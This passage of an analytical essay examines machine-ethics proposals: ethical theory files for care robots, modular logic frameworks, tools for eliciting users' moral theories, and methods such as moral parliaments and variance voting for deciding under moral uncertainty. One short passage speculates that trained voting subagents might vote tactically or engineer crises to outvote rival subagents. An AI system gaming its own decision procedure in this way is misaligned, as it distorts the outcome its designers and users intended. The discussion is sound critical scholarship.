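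The five needs come from Maslow's hierarchy: physiology, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation. Changing "all" to "agent" in each principle turns the utilitarian file into the egoist one, which shows how the theories are related. Users may also delete needs from the utilitarian file, so someone who doesn't value love can have a robot that leaves it out when maximising happiness. A utilitarian would object that love still matters if it makes other people happy.

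Rautenbach and Keet's divine command file reduces the Ten Commandments to six principles. They merge the first four into "blasphemy is wrong" and leave out the last because it forbids a desire rather than an action. The merged principle doesn't mention the Sabbath, which the first four commandments cover, so a robot using this file would cook Ada's lunch on that day. Members of a sect can add principles but not remove any.

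Kant thought that no list of duties could be complete and that people have to work out their duties case by case. Genet's Kantian file therefore contains only the two labels in the table, and users can't change them. One of them, "universallyWillable", names a test, but the file contains no instructions for carrying it out. A program can use labels such as "theft" and "lie" if it has definitions for them, but it needs a whole procedure to use "universallyWillable". Singh's version of the universal law test took about 100 lines of logic, plus background facts about trust.

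Software can check a Genet file against a published schema, but the check catches few mistakes. The schema requires an agent, at least one kind of patient, and thresholds between 0 and 100. It accepts any text as the name of a principle, so a misspelt "universalyWillable" would pass. It has no field for which principles users may add or remove, so it would also accept a divine command file without the ban on killing. It also allows a file labelled Kantian to state that consequences decide. Rautenbach and Keet point out that reversing the entry on consequences can cause four more deaths in the trolley problem.

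### Verdicts on three cases

Rautenbach and Keet tested the theories on the rail company's runaway train, on Mia and her care robot, and on the smart home that detects the daughter smoking marijuana. Mia is already very drunk when she asks for another drink. Marijuana is illegal where the family lives, and the home can alert the police, the parents, the daughter or nobody.

| Case | Utilitarian | Egoist | Kantian | Divine command |
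|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway train | Divert | Divert | Don't divert | Don't divert |
| Mia's drink | Refuse | Refuse | Serve | Either |
| Daughter's marijuana | Tell the police | Tell the parents | Tell the police | Tell the police |

No two columns are the same, and Rautenbach and Keet conclude that the choice of theory changes what a machine does. But they wrote the arguments for these verdicts by hand, in the style of a program that builds arguments, and added whatever facts and inferences each one needed. The table is therefore evidence about the theories only where the verdicts follow from the files and the facts of the case.

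### Mia's drink

The egoist robot, reasoning on Mia's behalf, refuses for these reasons:

1. Serving the drink satisfies Mia's need for esteem, because the robot does as she commands.
2. Mia is 85% drunk and her threshold for alcohol is 30%, so her command has no weight and serving is optional.
3. Serving is therefore good but not obligatory.
4. The drink would also harm her body, and her physiological needs matter too.
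5. Since serving is optional, the harm decides the matter, and the robot refuses.

The file has no weights for comparing esteem with health, so step 5 of the argument uses the threshold instead. If Mia had set her threshold at 90%, her command would still count, and the robot would have one need on each side and no way to choose between them. The refusal therefore depends on a setting that has nothing to do with egoism. The ordinary egoist formula wouldn't need that setting. If obedience were worth 1 to Mia and the harm were worth -5, the robot would refuse at any threshold.

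The verdict also conflicts with the muffin example in the paper's introduction, where the egoist robot bakes another batch to satisfy its owner's physiological needs. Mia's robot refuses to serve her because of her kidneys and her hangover. Both robots apply the same theory to the same need, but only Mia's takes later effects into account. The thresholds don't explain the difference. The muffin owner is trying to "eat away life's sorrows", which might count as an outside influence, but that would be a reason to give the request less weight.

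Rautenbach and Keet acknowledge that the time frame matters. They describe a drunk customer who would be happier tonight with another drink and worse off tomorrow, but whose hangover might persuade her to stop drinking. They think the reasoning program should choose the time frame, rather than the definition of the theory. That is reasonable, but it means that two robots can load the same egoist file and treat Mia differently.

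The Kantian argument has more serious problems. It is supposed to test whether the robot may refuse, but it applies the universal law test to obedience instead, and concludes that nothing is wrong with a world in which robots always obey their owners. This mistake doesn't change the verdict, because refusing passes the universal law test but fails the next one.

According to the second half of the argument, a robot that refuses treats Mia merely as a means to its own end of healing her. But the robot is trying to heal her for her own good, and because its only goal benefits her, she is an end of the action under Lindner and Bentzen's definition. It also isn't obvious that the robot uses anyone by keeping a bottle in the cupboard.

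The argument also omits the thresholds. The Kantian file sets the alcohol threshold at 50%, so Mia's request should lose weight when she is 85% drunk, just as it does in the egoist argument. Instead, the robot must serve her out of respect for her *rational* autonomy. If the threshold were applied, the Kantian robot would probably refuse, and the most striking disagreement in the table would disappear.

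The divine command verdict is better supported. None of the six principles mentions drink, so the robot may serve or refuse. Rautenbach and Keet leave that choice to the manufacturer. The verdict assumes that whatever the commands don't forbid is permitted, and that the next drink won't kill her.

### The daughter and the train

In the marijuana case, the utilitarian argument favours telling the police because doing so would make the public slightly safer, and the public contains more people than the family, whose esteem would suffer. The argument counts the people affected but ignores how much each gains or loses, which the file has no way to record. Suppose three family members would each lose 10 units of utility and 100,000 other people would each gain 0.0001. The total loss is 30 and the total gain is 10, so a utilitarian should not tell the police.

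The egoist argument uses the same forecast but gives priority to the family. The home tells the parents because they can deal with the problem without involving the police. This is a real difference between the theories, since both arguments assume the same consequences and differ only in whose welfare matters.

The divine command argument treats the ban on lying as the only relevant commandment. But a smart home that says nothing to the police hasn't lied to them. The ban restricts what the home may say if an officer asks, and until then the home could tell the police, the parents, the daughter or nobody. The only principle in the file that might favour one of these options is the one about respecting parents, which the argument doesn't mention. It might well favour telling the parents.

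For the Kantian verdict, Rautenbach and Keet imagine a world in which people report crimes only when it suits them. Many crimes would go unpunished, so they conclude that nobody could will such a world. But the family could describe its maxim differently, for example as dealing with a minor offence at home to help a child. That would probably still work if every family did it. Rautenbach and Keet also argue that reporting crimes selectively treats the police as a mere means, but a family that never contacts the police isn't using them for anything.

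The runaway train produces another real disagreement. A utilitarian counts five deaths as worse than one. A ban on killing can forbid diverting the train however many people are on the main track, but only if diverting it counts as killing and letting it run on doesn't. Rautenbach and Keet state this assumption and acknowledge that philosophers dispute it. The other two verdicts depend on further modelling choices. The Kantian one assumes that the company uses the worker as a means, which the usual Kantian reading denies. The egoist one replaces Maslow's needs with an accounting measure, because a rail company doesn't have human needs such as love.

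The theories themselves explain why utilitarianism and divine command theory disagree over the train, and why utilitarianism and egoism disagree over the daughter. The Kantian robot would serve Mia, and three theories agree on calling the police, because of the steps made by hand.

The example of the borrowed dose shows how much a program would have to add to the files. Someone could record that the medicine meets a physiological need of whoever gets it, and that Ada gains a little esteem if Cleo gets it. Returning the dose or keeping it would then help one person, and giving it away would help two. A utilitarian program that counted heads would give Cleo the dose, which is the right answer, but it would do the same if the dose were worth only 1 to her and 6 to Ada. The egoist file can't rank keeping the dose above giving it away, because Ada gains something from both. The divine command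 file rules out the lie but doesn't determine whether giving the dose away is theft. The Kantian file gives no verdict until someone supplies the two tests.

### Four models instead of one file

Berreby and colleagues wanted a program to derive such verdicts itself. They criticise an earlier system that forbids intentional killing but has to be told which actions are intentional killings. Its answers may be correct, but the designer has already done the moral reasoning. Their own framework divides the work among four models:

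- an action model, which works out what happens after each action;
- a causal model, which traces which events are consequences of which actions;
- a model of the good, which marks events as good or bad and gives them weights;
- a model of the right, which returns the permitted actions.

The first two contain no ethics, so a designer can change the theory without changing the description of the world, or change the description and see what the same theory permits. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, classifies the framework as modular, meaning that a designer can combine different types of ethical theory in it.

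Berreby and colleagues wrote the framework in Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which the designer supplies facts and rules and the software finds conclusions that fit them. Two of their rules for the right can be written, in simplified form, as

$$\text{forbidden}(a) \leftarrow \text{causes}(a,e) \wedge \text{killing}(e)$$

$$\text{forbidden}(a) \leftarrow \text{causes}(a,e) \wedge \text{involvesPeople}(e) \wedge \neg\,\text{aim}(a,e)$$

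The first is an example of a code of conduct, a category that includes religious commandments. The second is a version of Kant's humanity formula, which forbids an action that causes an event involving people when that event isn't the action's aim. The program permits an action unless it derives that the action is forbidden. The framework has no version of the universal law test.

They mention egoism but don't program it, though a designer could by changing the weights. To weigh an event, the program multiplies the number of affected people by their group's weight and by the weight of the value at stake, then subtracts the bad results from the good. If Ada's group contains only Ada and every other group has a weight of 0, the act utilitarian rule becomes an egoist one.

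The program's verdicts on the three experimental treatments show what the separation achieves. All three treatments kill some patients, and Gamma saves others by using the organs of those who die.

| Rule | Permitted if the good is being helpful | Permitted if the good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Benefits must at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
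| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
| Do not kill | None | None |
| Humanity formula | None | None |

The last two rows don't change, because those rules don't use the model of the good. Double effect always forbids Gamma, which uses deaths as a means to cures. It also forbids Alpha when the good is defined as being helpful, because Alpha kills more patients than it cures.

The first two rules are consequentialist and use the same model of the good, but they permit different treatments. Act utilitarianism compares each treatment with the alternatives, while the second rule evaluates each one separately. A Genet file would have the same entry for consequentiality in both cases, so a program couldn't determine from the file which rule to apply.

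The bottom row shows a flaw in the Kantian rule. The rule counts patients whose condition doesn't change as people involved in an event, and leaving them unchanged isn't the doctor's aim. It would therefore forbid a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth, even though Kant's formula concerns using people, not failing to help everyone. Berreby and colleagues describe their rules as one possible translation among many, and a reader who finds this one too strict can see which condition to change. The label "mereMeans" in a Genet file comes with no conditions that a reader could check.

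Likewise, in this framework, a ban on lying would forbid the smart home from staying silent only if the program derived that silence causes a lie. A designer who wanted that result would have to list a lie as an effect of staying silent, where the family could see it and object.

Berreby and colleagues hope to move the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself", and they have partly done so. The program works out that Gamma's cures depend on its deaths, but the designer still states that a cure is helpful, that the doctor aims to cure, and which actions are available. Giving no treatment isn't one of them. If it were, the doctor would have an option that the ban on killing permits.

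### Finding out which theory a person holds

An owner who has never heard of deontology can't choose a Genet file without help. In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) built and compared three tools that ask people questions and then assign them one of the four theories.

The first tool uses 34 questions from psychologists' scales for utilitarianism, egoism and belief in divine authority. The second describes short scenes, such as a student cheating in a test with a study app, and asks for ratings. It uses these to score how much a person values care ($C$), fairness ($F$), loyalty ($L$), authority ($A$) and sanctity ($S$), then estimates how willing the person would be to sacrifice one individual to save several:

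$$D = 3.25 - 0.21C - 0.09F + 0.04L - 0.04A - 0.16S$$

The intended cut-off between deontologists and utilitarians was 1.58. Someone who scores 3 on every value gets $D = 1.87$ and counts as a utilitarian, while someone who scores 4 on every value gets 1.41 and counts as a deontologist. In both tools, a deontologist is roughly someone who doesn't think like a utilitarian, which is very different from someone who follows Kant's ethics.

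The third tool presents six dilemmas and asks which of four principles the person would apply to each. The principle the person chooses most often wins, and a further question breaks ties. Only this tool offers people a version of Kant's own principle.

Twenty people completed the study, 17 computer science students and three people from a philosophy mailing list. Three used the first tool, nine the second and eight the third. On a standard usability scale, where scores above 68 are acceptable, the tools scored 79.2, 71.4 and 73.1. The tools classed 12 people as utilitarians, six as deontologists, two as egoists and nobody as a divine command theorist.

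To test the tools' accuracy, Seakgwa asked the same people how far they agreed with a plain description of each theory and how they judged some new scenarios. Only two of 24 comparisons between the tools' scores and these answers were statistically significant, and one of those came from the tool with three users. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one. Three people had chosen the utilitarian principle in all six dilemmas, but their utilitarian scores on the new scenarios were only 50%, 40% and 30%.

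The study is too small to show that the tools don't work. Seakgwa calculates that even with the groups of eight and nine, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.9 or more, which are rare in psychology. Some of the scenarios were also poor tests. In one, participants judge how wrong it would be to accept unlimited wealth from a genie who could have ended world poverty instead, which people who aren't utilitarians could also disapprove of.

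All 20 people gave both sets of answers, so the two can be compared. Agreement with the description of utilitarianism had almost no correlation with utilitarian judgements about the scenarios (−0.04), and the same was true for deontology (0.04). The correlation was 0.44 for egoism and 0.67 for divine command theory. So asking people directly which theory they agree with may not predict their judgements either, except perhaps about religion, where people are more likely to know what they think.

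Seakgwa suggests that most people may not have a single moral theory. After studying 960 people, the developers of the utilitarianism scale similarly thought that ordinary people have broad moral tendencies that can resemble a theory. The tools classed both moral philosophy specialists in Seakgwa's study as utilitarians. One described their own view as "something like" a permissive rule utilitarianism, and the other as a utilitarian form of virtue ethics or ethics of care. The tools chose the closest label available, but even these two might disagree with the decisions of a robot that used the standard utilitarian file.

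Offering four theories might still suit more owners than offering one, as Seakgwa argues, but nobody has tested this. An owner could also choose by looking at what each file would make the robot do in a few familiar situations, instead of answering questions about theories. Ada probably knows whether she wants her robot to lie to Ben, even if she doesn't know whether she is a Kantian.

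## What should a machine do when the rules disagree?

Ada may not know which theory she holds because she doesn't fully believe any of them. She might think that utilitarianism is probably right and still have some confidence in Kant. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which means divided confidence over which moral theory is correct. It would be harmless if the theories gave the same verdicts, but in the borrowed dose they don't:

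| Rule | Return | Keep | Give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Egoism on Ada's behalf | Forbidden | Required | Forbidden |
| Kant's two formulas together | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Divine command, default code | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden |

At least two of the four rules forbid each action, so a robot that acts only when all four agree has no permitted action. Leaving out egoism doesn't help, because utilitarianism still requires something that the other two forbid. A designer could add a tolerance to the utilitarian rule, but it would have to be at least 6 points to permit returning the dose, which produces 6 points less than giving it to Cleo. That tolerance would also permit keeping the dose, so the utilitarian rule would permit everything and no longer affect the decision.

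Other methods let the robot do something that one of the theories forbids. Many of them require a figure for Ada's confidence in each theory. Suppose her confidence is 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.1 in egoism, 0.3 in Kantian ethics and 0.2 in divine command theory. Real figures would be hard to get. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people concerned, but the questionnaires that Seakgwa tested hardly predicted people's own moral judgements.

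### The likeliest theory and the likeliest option

The simplest method is to follow the theory Ada has most confidence in, which is utilitarianism, so the robot gives Cleo the dose. The method needs very little information, but its answer depends on how the designer counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10% confidence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so the method selects egoism.

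The same thing can happen to Ada. If the designer lists utilitarianism about pleasure and utilitarianism about preferences separately, with 0.2 each, Kant's theory becomes the most likely and the robot returns the dose, even though Ada's views haven't changed and both versions of utilitarianism still favour giving the dose. A designer who dislikes a theory can therefore keep the robot from following it by listing its versions separately.

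Adding up the confidence behind each action avoids this problem. Returning the dose has 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, giving has 0.4 and keeping has 0.1, so the robot returns the dose however many versions of utilitarianism there are. This method needs a verdict from every theory, and a small change to one verdict can change what the robot does. If "Kant" meant only the humanity formula, which permits giving as well as returning, the confidence that giving is permissible would rise to 0.7 and the robot would give Cleo the dose.

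The method also ignores how much is at stake. If Cleo would die without the medicine and Ben wanted it only for a mild headache, the count would still be 0.5 to 0.4.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The main alternative treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. Each theory gives every action a choiceworthiness score, which measures how strongly the theory favours that action. The program multiplies each score by Ada's confidence in the theory, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

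For the borrowed dose, utilitarianism can use the total utility and egoism can use Ada's. Kant and divine command theory give no numbers, so suppose that each gives 0 to a permitted action and $-c$ to a forbidden one:

$$\text{Return: } 0.4 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.6$$

$$\text{Keep: } 0.4 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 6 - 0.5c = 3.0 - 0.5c$$

$$\text{Give: } 0.4 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 - 0.5c = 4.1 - 0.5c$$

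Keeping never wins, because it has the same penalty as giving and a lower score. The robot gives the medicine to Cleo if $c$ is below 5 and returns it to Ben if $c$ is above 5. Unlike the simpler methods, this one takes into account how much is at stake. If the dose were worth 90 to Cleo, giving would score $36.5 - 0.5c$, and $c$ would have to exceed 69.8 before the robot returned the medicine to Ben.

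The penalty $c$ is hard to set. A penalty of 5 means that breaking a promise is as bad on Kant's theory as losing 5 points of welfare is on the utilitarian theory. Neither theory contains anything that could confirm this. Kant doesn't measure wrongness in units of welfare, and a utilitarian doesn't think that breaking a promise is wrong in itself. The problem resembles comparing utilities between people, but people can agree that a broken leg is worse than a splinter. Ada could tell the designer how much welfare she would give up to keep a promise, but her answer would already be a compromise between her theories.

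### Absolute prohibitions

If $c$ is infinite, even a tiny confidence in an absolute prohibition outweighs any finite benefit, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. Many people would say that $c$ should be infinite because an absolute prohibition allows no exceptions, however large the benefit. But if Ada had one-in-a-million confidence in an absolute ban on withholding loans, and was otherwise a convinced utilitarian, her robot would have to return the dose even if Cleo died.

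Infinite penalties can also leave the robot with no guidance. Suppose the divine command code includes "give to the sick who ask", so that it forbids all three actions. Every action then has an expected score of minus infinity, so the program can't rank them. Although Ada has only 0.2 confidence in divine command theory, its badly written code prevents the other three theories from affecting the choice.

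Finite numbers can cause a similar problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. In Newberry and Ord's example, a theory holds that killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. If Ada has 0.1% confidence in this theory and her robot's drive to the pharmacy would kill 1,000 insects, the drive is as bad in expectation as killing one person, so the robot should probably stay at home. A defender could reply that we treat other unlikely dangers this way. For example, nobody should drive over a cardboard box that has a one in a thousand chance of containing a child. The reply has some force, but a driver can often check the box, and there is no similar way to check the theory. Someone could also control the robot just by inventing a theory with enormous stakes and persuading Ada not to rule it out completely.

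### Ranking the theories

A designer can avoid needing a common scale by ranking the theories instead of assigning each one a confidence level. The program applies the first theory, and if that leaves several actions open, it uses the second theory to choose between them, and so on.

If act utilitarianism comes first, the robot gives Cleo the dose, and the other theories matter only when two actions tie for best. Ties are rare when the scores are precise, so the lower theories have almost no influence. Ranking works better when the first theory usually permits several actions. For example, if the humanity formula comes first and utilitarianism second, the humanity formula permits both returning and giving, and utilitarianism then selects giving.

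Ranking the theories in a fixed order also means that a tiny gain by the first theory outweighs any loss by the second. This is the same problem of fanaticism, except that here it doesn't depend on numbers. Whoever sets the order has nearly all the power over what the machine does when the theories conflict.

### The moral parliament

Another method replaces the calculation with bargaining. Bostrom (2009) sketched a "parliamentary model" of moral uncertainty, which he had worked on with Toby Ord, and described it as a kind of metaphor. Newberry and Ord develop it further. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Ada's parliament has 40 utilitarians, 30 Kantians, 20 believers in divine command theory and 10 egoists. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

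Newberry and Ord propose proportional chances voting to prevent a majority from ignoring everyone else. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group's votes matter and larger groups have a reason to make concessions. But a real lottery might select something that nearly all the delegates detest, so Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should *believe* a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. This would be impossible to keep up in a real parliament, but it is possible here because the delegates are imaginary and the designer stipulates their beliefs.

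If Ada's delegates all vote for their favourite action, returning gets 50 votes, giving 40 and keeping 10. Under ordinary voting, the egoists would see that keeping can't win. They would switch to giving, because it is worth 1 to Ada and returning is worth 0, and the vote would be tied 50–50. The supposed lottery removes their reason to switch, because each vote for keeping raises its chance of being chosen by one percentage point.

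Delegates can also propose new options, which none of the earlier methods allows. The obvious one here is to ring Ben, give Cleo the dose if he agrees, and return it if he doesn't. Suppose he would agree with probability 0.6. The utilitarians value ringing at $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6$ and the original lottery at $0.5 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 6.6$. If they, the Kantians and the divine command delegates all vote for ringing, the lottery's value to the utilitarians rises to $0.9 \times 7.6 + 0.1 \times 6 = 7.44$. The Kantians and the divine command delegates gain too, because the chance of a forbidden act falls from 50% to 10%. All three groups therefore vote to ring Ben, giving that option 90 votes.

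A program would still need rules for bargaining. Once the others have agreed to vote for ringing, the utilitarians could raise the lottery's value to 8.4 by breaking the deal and voting for giving. The designer has to decide whether deals bind, which delegates may propose options, and what happens if a delegate makes threats. Newberry and Ord admit that they don't give a complete formal specification.

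Newberry and Ord's example shows how much the parliament leaves to judgement. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory she finds most likely, at 40%, counts only human welfare and favours the pie. Theories with a combined 50% of her credence permit the linguine, while those that permit the curry have only 30%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry anyway, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This seems a sensible guess, but a program would need a measure of how strongly each delegate objects to each dish.

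The parliament's main advantage over expected choiceworthiness is that it doesn't need a common scale. Suppose two theories have equal confidence and score three actions as follows:

| Action | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Expected choiceworthiness selects C, which scores 6 against 5 for each of the others. If we multiply the second theory's scores by ten, B scores highest, with 50 against 33 for C. The delegates would choose C in both cases, because C is worth 60% of the maximum to each side, while an even lottery between A and B is worth half.

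The parliament can also make inconsistent choices. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three actions ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A robot that faces these choices one pair at a time could keep undoing its own work. The delegates could avoid this by deciding all the robot's choices at once, but nobody could carry out that calculation. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty over facts is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent in this way. They think almost any approach to moral uncertainty that avoids fanaticism has a similar drawback.

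### Voting by trained programs

Ecoffet and Lehman turned voting into an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They tested it on small grid worlds based on trolley problems. Under their guiding principle of "proportional say", a theory's influence should depend on our confidence in it, not on the size of the numbers it assigns.

In Nash voting, a separate subagent represents each theory. Every subagent gets the same number of votes to use over a series of decisions, and the program multiplies its votes by the confidence placed in its theory. A subagent can vote for or against any action and save votes for decisions with higher stakes under its theory. Training makes each subagent better at getting outcomes that are better by its theory's standards.

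The subagents also learn to vote tactically. One that slightly prefers one action to another may spend all its votes on the first, so an action that is no subagent's favourite can't win, even if it is a good compromise. Leftover votes are worthless at the end, so a subagent spends its whole budget even when its theory has little at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that subagents could also learn to create crises for their rivals, though they didn't investigate whether this happens. For example, the utilitarian subagent might steer Ada's robot into situations where the Kantian one has to use up its votes preventing lies, and then outvote it for the rest of the day.

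The second method that Ecoffet and Lehman propose, variance voting, calculates the votes instead of letting subagents choose them. Theory $i$ casts this vote for action $a$:

$$\text{vote}_i(a) = \text{confidence}_i \times \frac{\text{value}_i(a) - \text{average}_i}{\text{spread}_i}$$

The program adds up the theories' votes and takes the action with the highest total. A theory's vote for action $a$ depends on the action's value under that theory, the average value, and the spread of values. The action's value is the value expected under the theory if the machine takes $a$ now and the compromise policy makes all later decisions. Without that condition, the value would be calculated as if the machine followed that theory alone afterwards. The average covers the actions available now, and the spread measures how widely the theory's values usually vary between actions.

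For the borrowed dose, the scores come out as follows:

| Theory | Confidence | Return | Keep | Give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.4 | −1.07 | −0.27 | 1.34 |
| Egoism | 0.1 | −0.89 | 1.40 | −0.51 |
| Kant | 0.3 | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Divine command | 0.2 | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Weighted total | | 0.19 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

The robot returns the dose because that option wins by a narrow margin. The designer doesn't have to choose $c$, because dividing by the spread cancels any finite penalty. But the method is equivalent to setting a penalty of about 5.3 utilitarian points, just over the threshold of 5.

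This hidden penalty depends on which actions the designer lists. Suppose the robot could return the dose at Ben's front door or his back door, and the designer enters these as two actions with the same utilities. Each now scores 0.10, while giving Cleo the dose scores 0.12, so the robot gives it to her, although it would have returned it if the designer had listed returning as a single action.

Every voting method has some fault of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system that leaves nothing to chance can have all three of these properties: no single voter always decides, an action that every voter ranks below another never wins, and adding an option never shifts the win from one existing option to another. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting lacks the second property. Variance voting lacks the third, as Ben's back door shows.

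### Arguments among stakeholders

The people affected by a machine may have firm rules without holding any theory. *The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, describes a component that takes in the rules of each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the user and the law, and builds arguments from them. It needs no confidence levels and doesn't count votes. One argument defeats another if their conclusions conflict and it has at least equal priority. The program looks for sets of arguments that can stand together, and if these sets contain conflicting duties, there is a dilemma. It can look for a way out at four levels:

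1. It works out what each stakeholder's own rules recommend.
2. It puts all the arguments together and sees which ones survive.
3. It combines rules from different stakeholders to build new arguments.
4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances.

As an example of the third level, suppose Ben's rule is that borrowers must return loans on time, and Cleo's is that medicine must go to whoever is ill. The law permits people to delay returning medicine in an emergency, and under a doctor's rule, Cleo's condition counts as an emergency. Neither rule is enough alone, but together they permit a delay, which defeats Ben's argument, so the robot gives Cleo the dose.

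Combining rules can also create new conflicts. In Liao and colleagues' main example, a smart speaker picks up evidence of a serious danger to society. The user's rules require it both to protect privacy and to report such dangers, while the manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission. The manufacturer also states that it does business in Norway, and the law requires such companies to obey the European data protection regulation. Combining these two adds a duty to obey the regulation, which resolves none of the existing conflicts and creates another. The fourth level gives priority to the law, so the speaker obeys the law and the regulation, reports the danger, and doesn't protect the user's privacy.

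It seems odd to obey a data protection regulation and give up on privacy. The result follows because the designer listed "comply with the law" and "protect privacy" as conflicting in the input. A user who disagreed would have to find that entry and challenge it.

Stakeholders could also manipulate the program through the kind of rule they write. Permissions normally defeat duties because they are meant to describe exceptions. A manufacturer that wrote "the speaker may ignore privacy" as a permission could defeat the user's duty at the second level, and the program might never reach the priority rules. Someone therefore has to decide who may write exceptions to whose rules. The stakeholders must also foresee which situations are morally sensitive, and even then the program may end with several equally good answers.

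### Hypothetical retrospection

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed judging a risky decision by imagining how we would look back on it from each possible outcome. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). They illustrate it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who takes the apple can regret missing a good chance of something much better, while someone who loses the toss can still defend the decision, despite ending up with nothing.

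The program treats each possible outcome as an argument for the action that led to it. An outcome of another action attacks this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
- Was this action also more likely to violate that principle?

For a utilitarian, a "violation" just means lower utility. The second question protects people who took a reasonable risk and were unlucky. The program selects the action whose unattacked outcomes have the greatest total probability.

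Kolker and colleagues tested it on a university library system. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system has data showing that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending it raises the student's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, but uses the others' data without their consent. If only passing matters, the system recommends the book. If a rule against misusing data also applies, that rule attacks every outcome of recommending the book, so its acceptability is 0. The system therefore makes no recommendation, an option with an acceptability of 0.3 because the utilitarian argument attacks it only when the student fails.

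In the borrowed dose case, each action has one certain outcome, and at least two theories attack it. All three actions have an acceptability of 0, so this version permits them all, including the lie. Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories can lead to the "worst of both worlds".

### The stolen insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the method to sequences of actions. The designer can now rank the theories, with ties allowed. If a higher-ranked theory prefers the plan under attack, it blocks attacks from lower-ranked theories. The program minimises a plan's "non-acceptability", which is the sum, over all the theories, of the probability that the plan leads to an outcome the theory attacks.

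The test case is an old dilemma. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. In the full version, a delivery is due in 200 minutes. In each ten-minute step without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. If Hal sets out for Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being caught. Once there, he has to search for the insulin, and he can leave money for it. Egoism for Hal counts only his welfare, while another theory counts only Carla's.

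| Theories and ranks | Selected plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, Hal's second | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, Carla's second | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's, Carla's and a ban on stealing, equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's and a ban on stealing without compensation first, Carla's second | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

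The first three rows are as expected. If Carla comes first, Hal may not expose her to any risk, even to avoid his own almost certain death, but if Hal comes first, any chance of saving him justifies the risk to her.

Kolker and colleagues' explanation of the 0.109 is less convincing. They suggest that it comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But the theory about Hal's welfare ranks stealing above waiting, so it would defend that choice even after he died. The figure also falls to 0 when Carla's welfare moves to second place. The attacks therefore probably come from outcomes in which Carla dies.

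They also say that compensation partly restores the plan's acceptability, from 0.237 to 0.147. But Carla's welfare also drops to second place in the same run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compensation.

A smaller version of the case gives the opposite result. Hal either waits two hours for his delivery, with a 16% chance of surviving, or steals the insulin at once, with a 75% chance. The program ranks utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing equally. The ban attacks every outcome of stealing, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1.0. Utilitarianism attacks waiting only when Hal dies, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, and the program concludes that Hal should wait because that number is lower.

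This shows a bias in the method. An absolute ban can easily reach the maximum score of 1.0, while a theory about welfare falls short whenever good luck is possible. If Hal's chance of surviving the wait were one in a million, waiting would score 0.999999 and still win. The ban has less effect in the full version, probably because Hal often dies or gets caught before he can steal anything.

The result also depends on whether theories or arguments are counted. The figure of 1.0 comes from counting each theory once per outcome, but the paper's formula counts every attacking argument, which would make it 3. In the borrowed dose case, counting theories gives 2 for returning the medicine and 3 for each of the other options, so the robot returns it. Counting arguments gives 4 for returning it and 3 for each of the others, so the robot may keep it or give it away, but not return it.

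A low score doesn't show that a plan is good, either. In another run, the researchers made getting the insulin a goal, limited the cost, and used Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing as the only moral theories. The selected plan involved theft and had a non-acceptability of 0. The cost limit had probably excluded every plan without theft, so no remaining plan was better under the ban. A company could get a perfect score for its machine by setting a goal that only bad plans can reach.

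The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm for small problems that need ethical scrutiny.

### Should egoism have a share?

It seems fair to give some weight to every theory Ada thinks might be true. But the theory in the mixture is the doctrine that machines should serve their owners, not egoism itself, and Ada's confidence in that doctrine could be much higher or lower than 0.1.

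Adding egoism to utilitarianism also counts Ada twice. Let $a$, $b$ and $d$ be the utilities of Ada, Ben and Cleo. The two theories together contribute

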